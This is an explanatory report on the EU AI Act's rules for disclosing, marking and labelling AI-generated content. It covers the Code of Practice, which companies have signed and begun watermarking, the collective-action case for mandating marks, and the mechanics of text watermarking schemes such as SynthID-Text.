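# The EU's AI labelling and watermarking rules, and the presumption against technology mandates

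## What do the EU's labelling rules require, and of whom?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and divides AI systems into four categories of risk. One category covers systems with "transparency risks", where people may not realise they are talking to a machine or may mistake a generated picture for a photograph. Article 50 of the Act does not ban these systems but requires the companies that make them, and some of the people and organisations that use them, to disclose that AI is involved. These requirements have applied since 2 August 2026, with a short delay for some older systems.

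Part of Article 50 is a duty to inform, familiar from consumer law. Another part is a technology mandate, a legal duty to build a product or run a service in a certain way. It requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to put a signal in the output that software can detect. The two parts bind different people and have different exceptions, so objections to one often don't apply to the other.

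### Providers, deployers and everyone else

The Act places its duties on providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system professionally, such as a publisher or an advertising agency.

Neither providers nor deployers have to be in Europe for the rules to apply. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a foreign provider must comply if people use its system's output in the Union, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. A foreign company that makes a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the Union is a deployer. A firm that retrains someone else's system and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. An open-source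 licence gives no exemption. Those who publish only a component, such as a model that is not yet a working AI system, fall outside Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to build in marking.

Private individuals have no duties as users. The Commission's examples include students who have AI write their homework and people who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. This changes once someone regularly earns money from the activity. Social networks and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to keep marks and labels intact. Article 50 does not require this, but other EU law, such as the Digital Services Act, may.

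### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Providers of chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems must design them so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the official wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The European Commission would allow this exception only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A programming assistant available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website or a robotic pet that closely imitates a live one does not.

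One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions will not. The Commission also asks that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, disclose whom they are acting for, though Article 50 itself does not require this.

### Marking what the system produces

Providers must also ensure that any system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text marks its output "in a machine-readable format" and that the output is detectable as artificial. A machine-readable mark is a signal, in the content or attached to it, that software can detect but people normally cannot see.

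The Act adds that the technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This qualifier appears in the sentence about the quality of the marks, but not in the preceding sentence, which imposes the duty to mark. On a plain reading, a provider can therefore cite technical limits to justify a weak mark, but not to justify leaving the mark out.

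Providers need not mark output where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists other output that the Commission considers out of scope: short strings of numbers or letters, source code, messages sent only between machines, and material that stays inside a closed industrial or production process, such as intermediate film footage.

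### Labelling deepfakes and some published text

Deployers must attach a visible label telling the reader or viewer that AI made or altered the content, but only to two kinds of material.

One is the deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the European Commission's three tests, content qualifies only if it closely resembles its subject, the subject exists or plausibly could exist or have existed, and the result could mislead people about its authenticity. The third test depends partly on what the audience expects, so special effects in a feature film will usually fail it and need no label. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not hamper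 enjoyment of the work.

The other kind is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's long list of such matters includes elections, public health, law enforcement, and scientific and cultural developments that may be subjects of public debate. However, the exception is nearly as broad as the rule. No label is needed if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance, or an editor must have the power to change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking does not count. A newspaper that properly edits its AI-drafted articles therefore does not have to label them under the Act.

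Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to an emotion-recognition or biometric categorisation system. All the duties have exceptions for law enforcement. All the required information must be clear and must reach people no later than their first encounter with the system or content.

### Why a mark is not a label

Marking and labelling are separate duties, although both concern "labelling AI content". The provider inserts a mark for software to detect, whether or not anybody will ever look for it, while the deployer's label is for the audience. The European Commission says explicitly that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools.

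| Content | Mark from the provider? | Visible label from the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Homework essay that a student had a chatbot write | Yes | No, personal use |
| Deepfake that a private person posts on social media | Yes | No, personal use |
| Advertisement with a deepfake of a celebrity | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfake in an evidently satirical programme | Yes | Yes, in a lighter form |
| AI-drafted news article, checked by an editor, with a publisher responsible for it | Yes | No |
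| AI-written public-health news that nobody has checked | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | No | No |

For text, the marking duty is very broad but the labelling duty is quite narrow. Most AI-written text that people read will have no label, but it will have a mark if the provider complies.

### The law, the Code and the guidelines

Only the Act is binding. Much of the detail that people attribute to "the EU rules" is in two other documents, which explain how to comply with the Act.

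The Code of Practice came out on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies choose whether to sign. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since judged the Code adequate for showing compliance. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in its preamble that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so a company could follow the Code and still be in breach.

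A provider or deployer that doesn't sign the Code and chooses its own method must prove that the method is adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess this individually. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information. Signing is therefore voluntary but clearly easier, at least for a company that operates in many member states.

According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code adds no obligations beyond the Act. This is true in that signing is voluntary. But Article 50 does not contain the word "watermark" or set a minimum length for text. Both come from the drafters' interpretation of what the Act's general terms currently require, which the AI Office, the Commission's AI body, is to review at least every two years.

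The Act prevails where it differs from the Code, and the two seem to differ on one point that matters to publishers. The Act exempts a text from labelling only if the text has had a real review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) defines text that needs a label as text that has had no review and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this definition leaves out an unreviewed article for which a publisher holds editorial responsibility, although the Act would require a label on it.

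The Commission's guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, deal with scope: who is a provider, what counts as a deepfake, and when it is obvious that a person is interacting with AI. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) settled the content only thirteen days before the duties began and left formal adoption until translations were ready. By early November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) were available in 23 languages.

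### What the Code asks for text

Image files and text documents in PDF, Word or HTML format can store information about their origin. For these files, Bontcheva and colleagues ask for two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata, which is information stored with the file in a way that reveals tampering, and a watermark in the content itself. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, has nowhere to store metadata, so they ask only for a watermark, which in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words.

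The Code exempts "very short text", currently defined as fewer than 200 tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. The drafters chose this threshold because current techniques reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect to lower it as methods improve. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold first appeared in the final version.

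A provider could identify its model's text without altering the choice of words by keeping a copy of everything the model writes and checking suspect text against the archive. The Code calls this logging and allows it only as a supplement, subject to privacy safeguards. The first draft had required logging or a similar technique "where necessary", as Freshfields notes, but the final version made it optional. A signatory may replace the standard layers with another technique only if it can prove to the authorities that the alternative performs at least as well. At present, signatories have to watermark chat text longer than 200 tokens.

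Marks are of little use without a detector, and every provider that signs must offer one, generally free of charge. The public must have access to the detector for images, audio and video that it may encounter. Watermarks in free-form text are less reliable and "may produce misleading or low-confidence results", so a provider may restrict the detector for such text to verified experts, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until better methods become standard.

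The performance requirements are detailed but loose. Signatories must test whether their marks survive common changes, including paraphrase and translation into another language and back, as well as deliberate attempts to remove or copy them. They must show "low error rates", but the Code sets no numerical limit, either for marks missed or for unmarked text reported as marked. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own benchmarks. Each company's watermark also needs its own detector, so someone checking a doubtful text might have to try them all. By 2 February 2027, signatories must offer a way round this, such as a shared detector or a public signpost in the content that points to the right one.

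The Code is simpler for deployers. The visible label should show the letters "AI", and people must be able to notice it without clicking or searching. The EU supplies a free, optional icon. Audio deepfakes need a short spoken notice at the start, or another audible signal that the deployer has explained to the public.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

All of Article 50 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the Digital Omnibus gave some providers until 2 December 2026, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the extension covers only the marking duty, and only for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August. Providers of systems launched since then have had to mark their output from the start, and the duties to give notice and to label still applied from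 2 August. Nobody has to go back and label content from before August.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Authorities can take proportionality into account for smaller firms.

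National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product rules, do most of the enforcement. Under the European Union's Omnibus regulation, the AI Office generally has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, and of systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. These include the biggest developers' chatbots. The European Commission describes the AI Office's role as limited, which is fair given the number of systems it covers but perhaps not given their importance. A newspaper that uses one of these chatbots remains under its national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

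### Who has signed, and what Anthropic does

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral had all signed as providers. Elon Musk's xAI was not on the list. The Act still binds xAI, but the company has to demonstrate compliance another way.

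The Commission's list shows that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed a commitment to watermark text, but it does not record which companies have begun to do so.

In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 versions of Claude, including some released well before August. For six of the older versions, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Files such as PNG and JPEG images get a content credential, which is signed information about the file's origin that follows an industry standard called C2PA.

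Anthropic marks output worldwide, so even users in Brazil or Japan receive watermarked text because of commitments made under a European law. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services also get the text watermark, but they get content credentials only where the service lets Claude create files. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, is also covered, although the Commission excludes source code itself from the marking duty.

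Anthropic tells users that the watermark does not change the meaning, quality or readability of the text. It also cautions that a mark proves little about who wrote a text, because people often have Claude proofread, translate or summarise their own writing, and the result can carry a mark even though the ideas and much of the wording are theirs. The absence of a mark also proves little, since the passage may be too short or someone may have paraphrased it.

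Anyone can check a file for a Claude credential with a free online tool. The detector for text watermarks is in private preview, and access is by application for the kinds of expert body that the Code names and for selected businesses that need it for their own compliance. For now, members of the public can't check text for the watermark.

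## Why require marks by law instead of leaving them to companies?

The preamble of the AI Act explains why lawmakers wanted AI-made content marked, but not why companies would fail to mark it without a law. Supporters of the rules usually argue that a company that marks its output when its competitors don't will lose customers to them. What AI companies have done since 2022 is a reasonable test of that argument.

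### The harms the lawmakers had in mind

Recital 133, the paragraph of the preamble that introduces the marking duty, states that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from authentic content. It lists the risks of misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation, consumer deception and a loss of trust in public information. When enforcement began in August, CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* (2026) described the aim more mildly, as making sure people know when they are dealing with AI or looking at something it made. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's guidelines similarly, as aiming to let users make informed decisions and anyone verify where an output came from.

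Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, traces the idea of marking text to a 2023 opinion of the French national committee for digital ethics. The G7 then discussed it at a meeting in Japan before it entered the Act. Souverain argues that people should be able to distinguish human from machine writing because confusing the two may do social and psychological harm, a justification that has little to do with fraud.

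The lawmakers therefore want partly to prevent harm and partly to give people a right to know. Someone who believes in that right doesn't need proof of harm to support a marking rule. But a hidden mark in a chat reply does little for the right to know, because the reader can't see it and at present can't test for it. So the case for marking text has to rest mainly on preventing harm.

The recital gives no figures for the size of that harm, and there seems to be no good estimate from 2025 or 2026 of how much deception, manipulation or lost trust a marking duty would prevent. To estimate the fraud prevented, one would have to multiply total losses from AI-assisted fraud by the share of the fraudulent content that carries a mark, the share of marked content that somebody checks, and the share of checks that change what the victim does. As an invented example, if AI-written messages caused €1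 billion of losses a year, half of them from marked messages, and people checked one message in a hundred and always acted on the result, the marks would prevent €5 million of losses, or 0.5%.

Companies and researchers have tended to regard pictures and sound as a more serious problem than text. OpenAI said in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had put audiovisual content first because this was "widely considered to present higher levels of risk". The harms in the recital are plausible, and it is easy to see how deception by deepfakes causes harm. But nobody had measured the size of the problem for ordinary text when lawmakers acted.

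### The collective-action argument

In a collective-action problem, everyone in a group would be better off if all of them did something, but each has a reason not to. Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar chatbots. Each would gain a little from marks on AI text, for instance because it could keep machine-written text out of its training data. Suppose this gain is worth 2 to each company if both mark their text and 1 if only one does, and that a company which marks alone loses customers worth 5 to its rival.

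| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 4, B gains 6 |
| A does not mark | A gains 6, B loses 4 | Both gain 0 |

A does better by not marking, whatever B does. It gets 6 instead of 2 if B marks, and 0 instead of a loss of 4 if B does not. B is in the same position, so neither marks and both get 0, although each would get 2 if both marked. A law that binds both companies removes the option not to mark, and both could sensibly support it.

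The result holds only if customers dislike marks enough to leave, have an unmarked rival to go to, and the companies gain something when everybody marks. If the companies gain nothing, they would not mark their output even without a rival, and the problem is an externality, because the benefit goes to teachers, readers and others who are not paying for the chatbot. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe the incentives more in this way, with society benefiting from marks while providers often want to sell content that shows no sign of its origin. A law can correct an externality too, but its supporters then have to show that outsiders gain more than users lose, not just that the companies would agree to it.

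### OpenAI's unused watermark

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he devised a text watermark while at OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. OpenAI's leadership decided not to deploy it. According to Aaronson, they mainly worried that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor without a watermark.

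The Wall Street Journal reported on the unused tool in August 2024. Willison (2024) quotes its account of two surveys OpenAI carried out in April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, of ChatGPT users, 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and using a product less is not the same as leaving it. Still, the results gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait.

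OpenAI gave a different explanation in public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the company confirmed the tool existed by updating an older blog post after the newspaper's story. OpenAI said in the update that the watermark was "trivial" for bad actors to get around, for example by having another model reword the text. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a language that is not their own. Even a low rate of false positives, where a detector reports unmarked text as marked, would produce many errors across large volumes of text.

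Both accounts could be true. Aaronson worked at OpenAI, but the scheme it rejected was his own. The company had little reason to tell the public that it feared losing customers. The surveys make his account credible, and the technical weaknesses were real. OpenAI's decision therefore supports the collective-action argument but does not show that competition was the only obstacle.

### Google marked its text without a law

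Google is a counterexample. It has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, although no law required it to and OpenAI was selling unmarked text at the time. Its system, SynthID, closely resembles Aaronson's scheme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes that Google compared user feedback on marked and unmarked text in a test with a sample of 20 million and found no difference.

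However, Google strictly limited who could check for the mark. Aaronson says this made the watermark of little use to his academic colleagues, who had been "begging" him for a way to detect cheating. Mowshowitz instead calls Google's detector public, but Aaronson's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific about text and about who had asked for access.

The restriction may explain why Google could act alone. A student who hands in an essay written by Gemini has little to fear from a mark that the university can't read. Customers mind being found out more than they mind a statistical pattern they will never notice, so a company loses few customers by adding a watermark without an open detector, but the watermark also does less good. Google's example shows that a company will sometimes add a mark voluntarily, but not that companies will voluntarily let people check for it.

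### What changed in 2026

Anthropic could have marked its text years earlier, since Aaronson had given a talk there about his scheme, but it began only when the EU duty took effect. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that Anthropic disclosed the change in a help-centre update rather than a product announcement, which suggests that the company saw it as compliance rather than a selling point. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) also called the move "regulatory-driven".

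Some customers were angry. In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology blog Daring Fireball called it "patently offensive" that anything besides the customer's own needs should influence the text. Mowshowitz quotes another user who felt drawn towards open models, which people can run themselves, even if the watermark was harmless. Mowshowitz thinks many of the complaints come from people who simply don't want to get caught using AI. He also thinks they would gain nothing from switching to ChatGPT, because it would soon have marks too.

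This turned out to be wrong for users outside the EU. In October, OpenAI announced a text watermark only for eligible ChatGPT users in the EU. Reece (2026), a software developer who considers the exercise "largely misguided", contrasted this with Anthropic's worldwide rollout and hoped OpenAI's watermark would not spread. Business customers who reach OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or API, can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI says this lets customers decide how watermarking fits their own legal obligations.

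OpenAI began marking images without waiting for the EU AI Act, but it used text marks only where a law required them, even though it had a working text watermark for years. It has attached content credentials to images since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, then extended the work to text in October "in the EU, to comply with the EU AI Act".

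That is good evidence that the EU rule changed behaviour, but weaker evidence about why OpenAI had held back, because text marks are also easier to remove than image marks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic's decision is also hard to reconcile with the argument. If customers were as ready to leave as the argument assumes, Anthropic should lose many of them by marking text in America while OpenAI does not. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic didn't want the trouble of separating European traffic from the rest, and that it might separate them later if universal marking proved to be a bad idea.

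### Image generators before the duty applied

Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how much marking companies did before the law required it. They chose 50 widely used image generators. Ten came from companies that run their own models, 30 from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They asked each generator for at least two pictures, including one of "A PhD student" and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. If a system refused the Trump picture, they asked for one of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They then searched the files for metadata, watermarks and content credentials. They also read each system's documentation and, where they could, its code.

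They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though in five of those it appeared in only some of the images. Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) added one to the deepfake automatically, and another five did so only in the free version or if the user chose it, for a total of nine (18%).

| Type of system | Number tested | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible label |
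|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that does not disclose its model | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Twelve systems stored their marks in metadata, which is easy to remove, and only eight used a watermark in the image itself. The researchers could have missed secret watermarks and may have lost some metadata on systems without a download button, so the true share of marked images could be somewhat higher. The tests also took place more than a year before the duty applied, so they don't measure compliance with it.

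Most of the large companies marked their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest they did so out of self-interest, since many also run search engines or social networks and want to keep unidentified AI images out of those services and their training data. Most developers of small apps had no such reason. Many rented a model from a company that marks its own output, but the mark did not automatically come with the model. OpenAI's opt-in for business customers could lead to the same gap in text.

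Five of the nine systems with visible labels let users remove them, some by ticking a box and others by paying. People who will pay to remove a label dislike it, so a company that made its labels permanent would probably lose some customers. This supports the collective-action argument fairly directly for visible labels. Competition seems to have been much less of an obstacle to invisible marks on images, at least among the largest companies.

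### Fraud, education and training data

Supporters claim several benefits besides those in the recital, including that marks would help to trace fraud. The detectors that Anthropic and OpenAI have built can't identify the fraudster, because they show only whether the company's mark is present, not which user generated the text. Watermarks can carry more information, such as the date or the model, but Souverain notes that the simpler kind needs less computation and is the most widely used. A careful fraudster will in any case remove the mark or use a model without one. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concluded that watermarks would mainly help to manage content from popular models and would be "of limited use in high-stakes settings".

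Education is a better case. Teachers want a detector, the text is usually long enough, and many students who cheat will not put much effort into hiding it. Mowshowitz observes that anyone could already edit an essay until it passed Pangram, a commercial detector that needs no watermark, yet hardly anybody does. This observation is informal, but it suggests that even a removable mark would catch or deter some cheating. Educational organisations may apply for Anthropic's text detector, and OpenAI's *Content provenance* says that academic institutions can apply for access too.

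But universities already have Pangram, an AI-text detector, so a watermark is useful to them only for what it adds to Pangram. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* (2026) welcomes the new rules for the sake of transparency, but warns that people need a shared understanding of what a mark means. Otherwise, a student who had Claude polish an essay could be treated the same as one who had Claude write it.

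Marks could also help companies keep AI-written text out of the data they use to train new models. Experiments have shown that models can get worse when they are trained repeatedly on the output of other models, a process called model collapse. This benefit fits the collective-action argument best, because the companies themselves would gain from it and each depends on the others to mark their output. However, filtering out a competitor's text would require a shared detector, and the value of doing so is still a prediction.

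### California and China made different choices

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU duty and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Barnes & Thornburg explain that it applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors, whereas the EU has no minimum size. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. Aaronson had hoped that California would solve the collective-action problem and saw no reason to leave text out. But the exemption matches OpenAI's claims in 2024 that audiovisual content was riskier and that text marks were easy to defeat.

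China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text, images, audio and video. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, a visible label, which in text can be a short notice at the beginning or end. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks. They also require online platforms to check for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-made. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places no such duty on platforms.

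The EU is unusual in relying on an invisible signal for most text. California chose not to regulate text, while China chose a notice that readers can understand, though anyone who copies the text can delete it.

### Perhaps the marks were not worth having

Companies may have left text unmarked because marking it wasn't worthwhile. Businesses often avoid doing things their customers dislike, and this isn't usually called a market failure. If the law makes every company add a watermark, customers who dislike watermarks will still dislike them but can't switch to a company that doesn't use them. The technology was also immature. The European Commission's study of the available methods, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), appeared two years after the EU adopted the Act, and Souverain found in 2025 that no method met all four of the Act's quality standards.

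How much weight this deserves depends on why customers object. If a student dislikes watermarks because a teacher might discover the use of AI, the rule is working as intended, and customer preferences are a poor measure of its value. But lawmakers should count the harm to a writer who fears a false accusation or who uses AI to write in a second language. Fear of being caught is probably not the only reason for objecting, since 69% of ChatGPT users expected false accusations.

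Google would presumably have gone on marking its text without the mandate, so the rule adds only the marks from other companies and the detectors that all of them must now provide. Anyone can still download an open model and run it without a mark. Of the 40 image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues took from search results and app stores, only three came from providers in an EU country, which will make enforcement harder. The law lets the largest companies compete with each other on more equal terms in Europe, but they still compete with others that it may not reach.

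## How is text watermarked, and does it make the writing worse?

A language model picks most of its words partly at random, and a text watermark steers that randomness with a secret key. Some watermarks make certain words more likely, which slightly lowers quality. Others, including Claude's, leave each word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. The blogger John Gruber, the best-known critic of Claude's watermark, described the first kind, which Claude doesn't use, but part of his complaint still applies.

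### How a model picks the next word

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. At each step the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 tokens or more. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka gives the example of the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Nearly all the probability falls on "Berlin", which came up 9,997 times in 10,000 draws in his illustration. But after "The weather today is cold and", "grey" and "overcast" are both likely, so the model will sometimes write one and sometimes the other. Raschka's short weather report contains seven such choices between two words, which makes 128 possible versions.

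A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. At temperature 1, the software draws with those probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "grey" rises to about 0.69, and at temperature 0 the software always picks "grey". Most chatbots don't run at temperature 0, because some variation usually improves the text.

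The draw is rarely strictly random. Computers usually calculate a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the sequence. To add a watermark, the provider calculates the seed from its secret key and the last few tokens of the text. It can later repeat the calculation on a suspect passage and check whether the words fit the key better than chance would explain.

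### Red and green lists

One family of watermarks changes the probabilities of the tokens a model can choose. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) describes the standard version, known as KGW. At each step, the software uses the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token. The lists change from one token to the next, so no word is always favoured. Anyone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens, and a text with far more of them than chance would produce is probably watermarked.

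Adding 2 to a token's score, as Verma and colleagues do in one illustration, multiplies its weight in the draw by about 7.4. If half of all tokens are green, our two words have four equally likely colour combinations. When only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.92. When only "overcast" is green, the probability of "grey" falls to 0.17. In the other two cases, both words have the same colour and its probability stays at 0.6. The average of the four cases is 0.57, so "grey" has become slightly less likely overall and "overcast" slightly more likely.

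The distortion is small here because both words are reasonable, but it matters more when one is a mistake. If the wrong word has a probability of 0.01 and the right word 0.99, the same calculation raises the wrong word's average probability to 0.023, so the model makes the mistake more than twice as often.

### Aaronson's scheme

Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, proposed keeping the model's probabilities and replacing only the random choice of the next token. If several tokens are equally likely, the software calculates a number for each from the key and the preceding tokens, then picks the token with the highest number. The choice looks random to anyone without the key. The scheme is a "sort of wrapper" around the neural network and changes nothing inside it.

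When the probabilities differ, the software has to give likelier tokens a better chance. The key gives each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. (Verma and colleagues write the rule with logarithms, but it picks the same token.) Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. "Grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or 0.31, and "overcast" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or 0.41, so the model writes "overcast".

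Across all the numbers the key could have produced, the rule picks "grey" exactly 60% of the time. It turns each token's number into a random waiting time, like the wait for a bus, and picks the token with the shortest wait. If buses on two lines arrive at random, at average rates of 0.6 and 0.4 an hour, the next bus has a 60% chance of being from the more frequent line.

In the plain version of the scheme, however, the key and the text so far completely determine the next word, so the model can give the same answer every time someone repeats a question. The cryptographers Christ, Gunn and Zamir later designed a version with a stronger guarantee that no practical test can tell the marked model from the unmarked one without the key, even after many questions.

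### The tournament behind Claude's watermark

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text and described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), published in Nature. The method uses a knockout tournament between possible next words.

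The software combines the key with the last four tokens to make a seed. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament, as though by tossing a coin. For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. It pairs them at random. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, and a random choice settles ties. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new scores, and the final winner becomes the next word of the answer.

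Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running every round literally would require more than a billion candidates for each word. It is easier to calculate how each round changes the probabilities and then draw once at the end. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), a paper on watermarks that carry longer messages, treats SynthID-Text in this round-by-round form.

In one round with our two words, the software draws two candidates. Both are "grey" with probability 0.36, both are "overcast" with probability 0.16, and there is one of each with probability 0.48. The key only affects the result when there is one of each. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins every mixed pair, and its probability rises to 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84. If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", and its probability falls to 0.36. If the scores are equal,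 "grey" wins half of the mixed pairs, and its probability stays at 0.6.

| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | New probability of "grey" | New probability of "overcast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In general, a word's new probability is p(1 + g − average g), where p is its original probability, g is its score, and average g is the average score of all the words, weighted by their probabilities. When "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, the average is 0.6, so the new probability of "grey" is 0.6 × (1 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.84, as in the table.

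The watermark can be detected even though the average hasn't changed. Without a watermark, the chosen word has a score of 1 half the time. After one round of the tournament, that rises to 62%. The detector looks for this excess of 1s across the whole text.

### What the calculation proves

The same result holds for any number of words and any starting probabilities. A coin toss decides each word's score g, so g is one half on average, and so is the weighted average of the scores. The new probability is therefore p(1 + ½ − ½) on average, which is p. Each further round starts from the probabilities the previous round produced and also leaves them unchanged on average.

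This result holds for any standard of quality. If every possible text is as likely as it would be without the watermark, the expected quality of an answer is also the same, whoever judges it. The result doesn't depend on whether words like "grey" and "overcast" mean the same thing.

But the calculation covers only one word, and doesn't by itself extend to a whole answer. If the same four tokens appear twice in an answer, they produce the same seed and favour the same continuation, which can make the model repeat itself in a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by not watermarking a token when the four before it have already been used as a seed in the same answer. Dathathri and colleagues prove that each complete answer is then as likely as it would be without the watermark, averaged over keys. In the configuration they tested, the guarantee doesn't extend to several answers to the same question.

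What users get can also differ from the average over keys. A company may keep one key for millions of conversations, and chat software typically puts the same few formatting tokens before every reply, so the first word gets the same seed each time. Suppose a model would normally begin 30% of its replies to some type of borderline request with a refusal. Under Aaronson's scheme, with the same key and the same preceding tokens, it would refuse either all of those requests or none of them, even though the average over keys would still be 30%. This matters less further into a text, where the preceding tokens vary.

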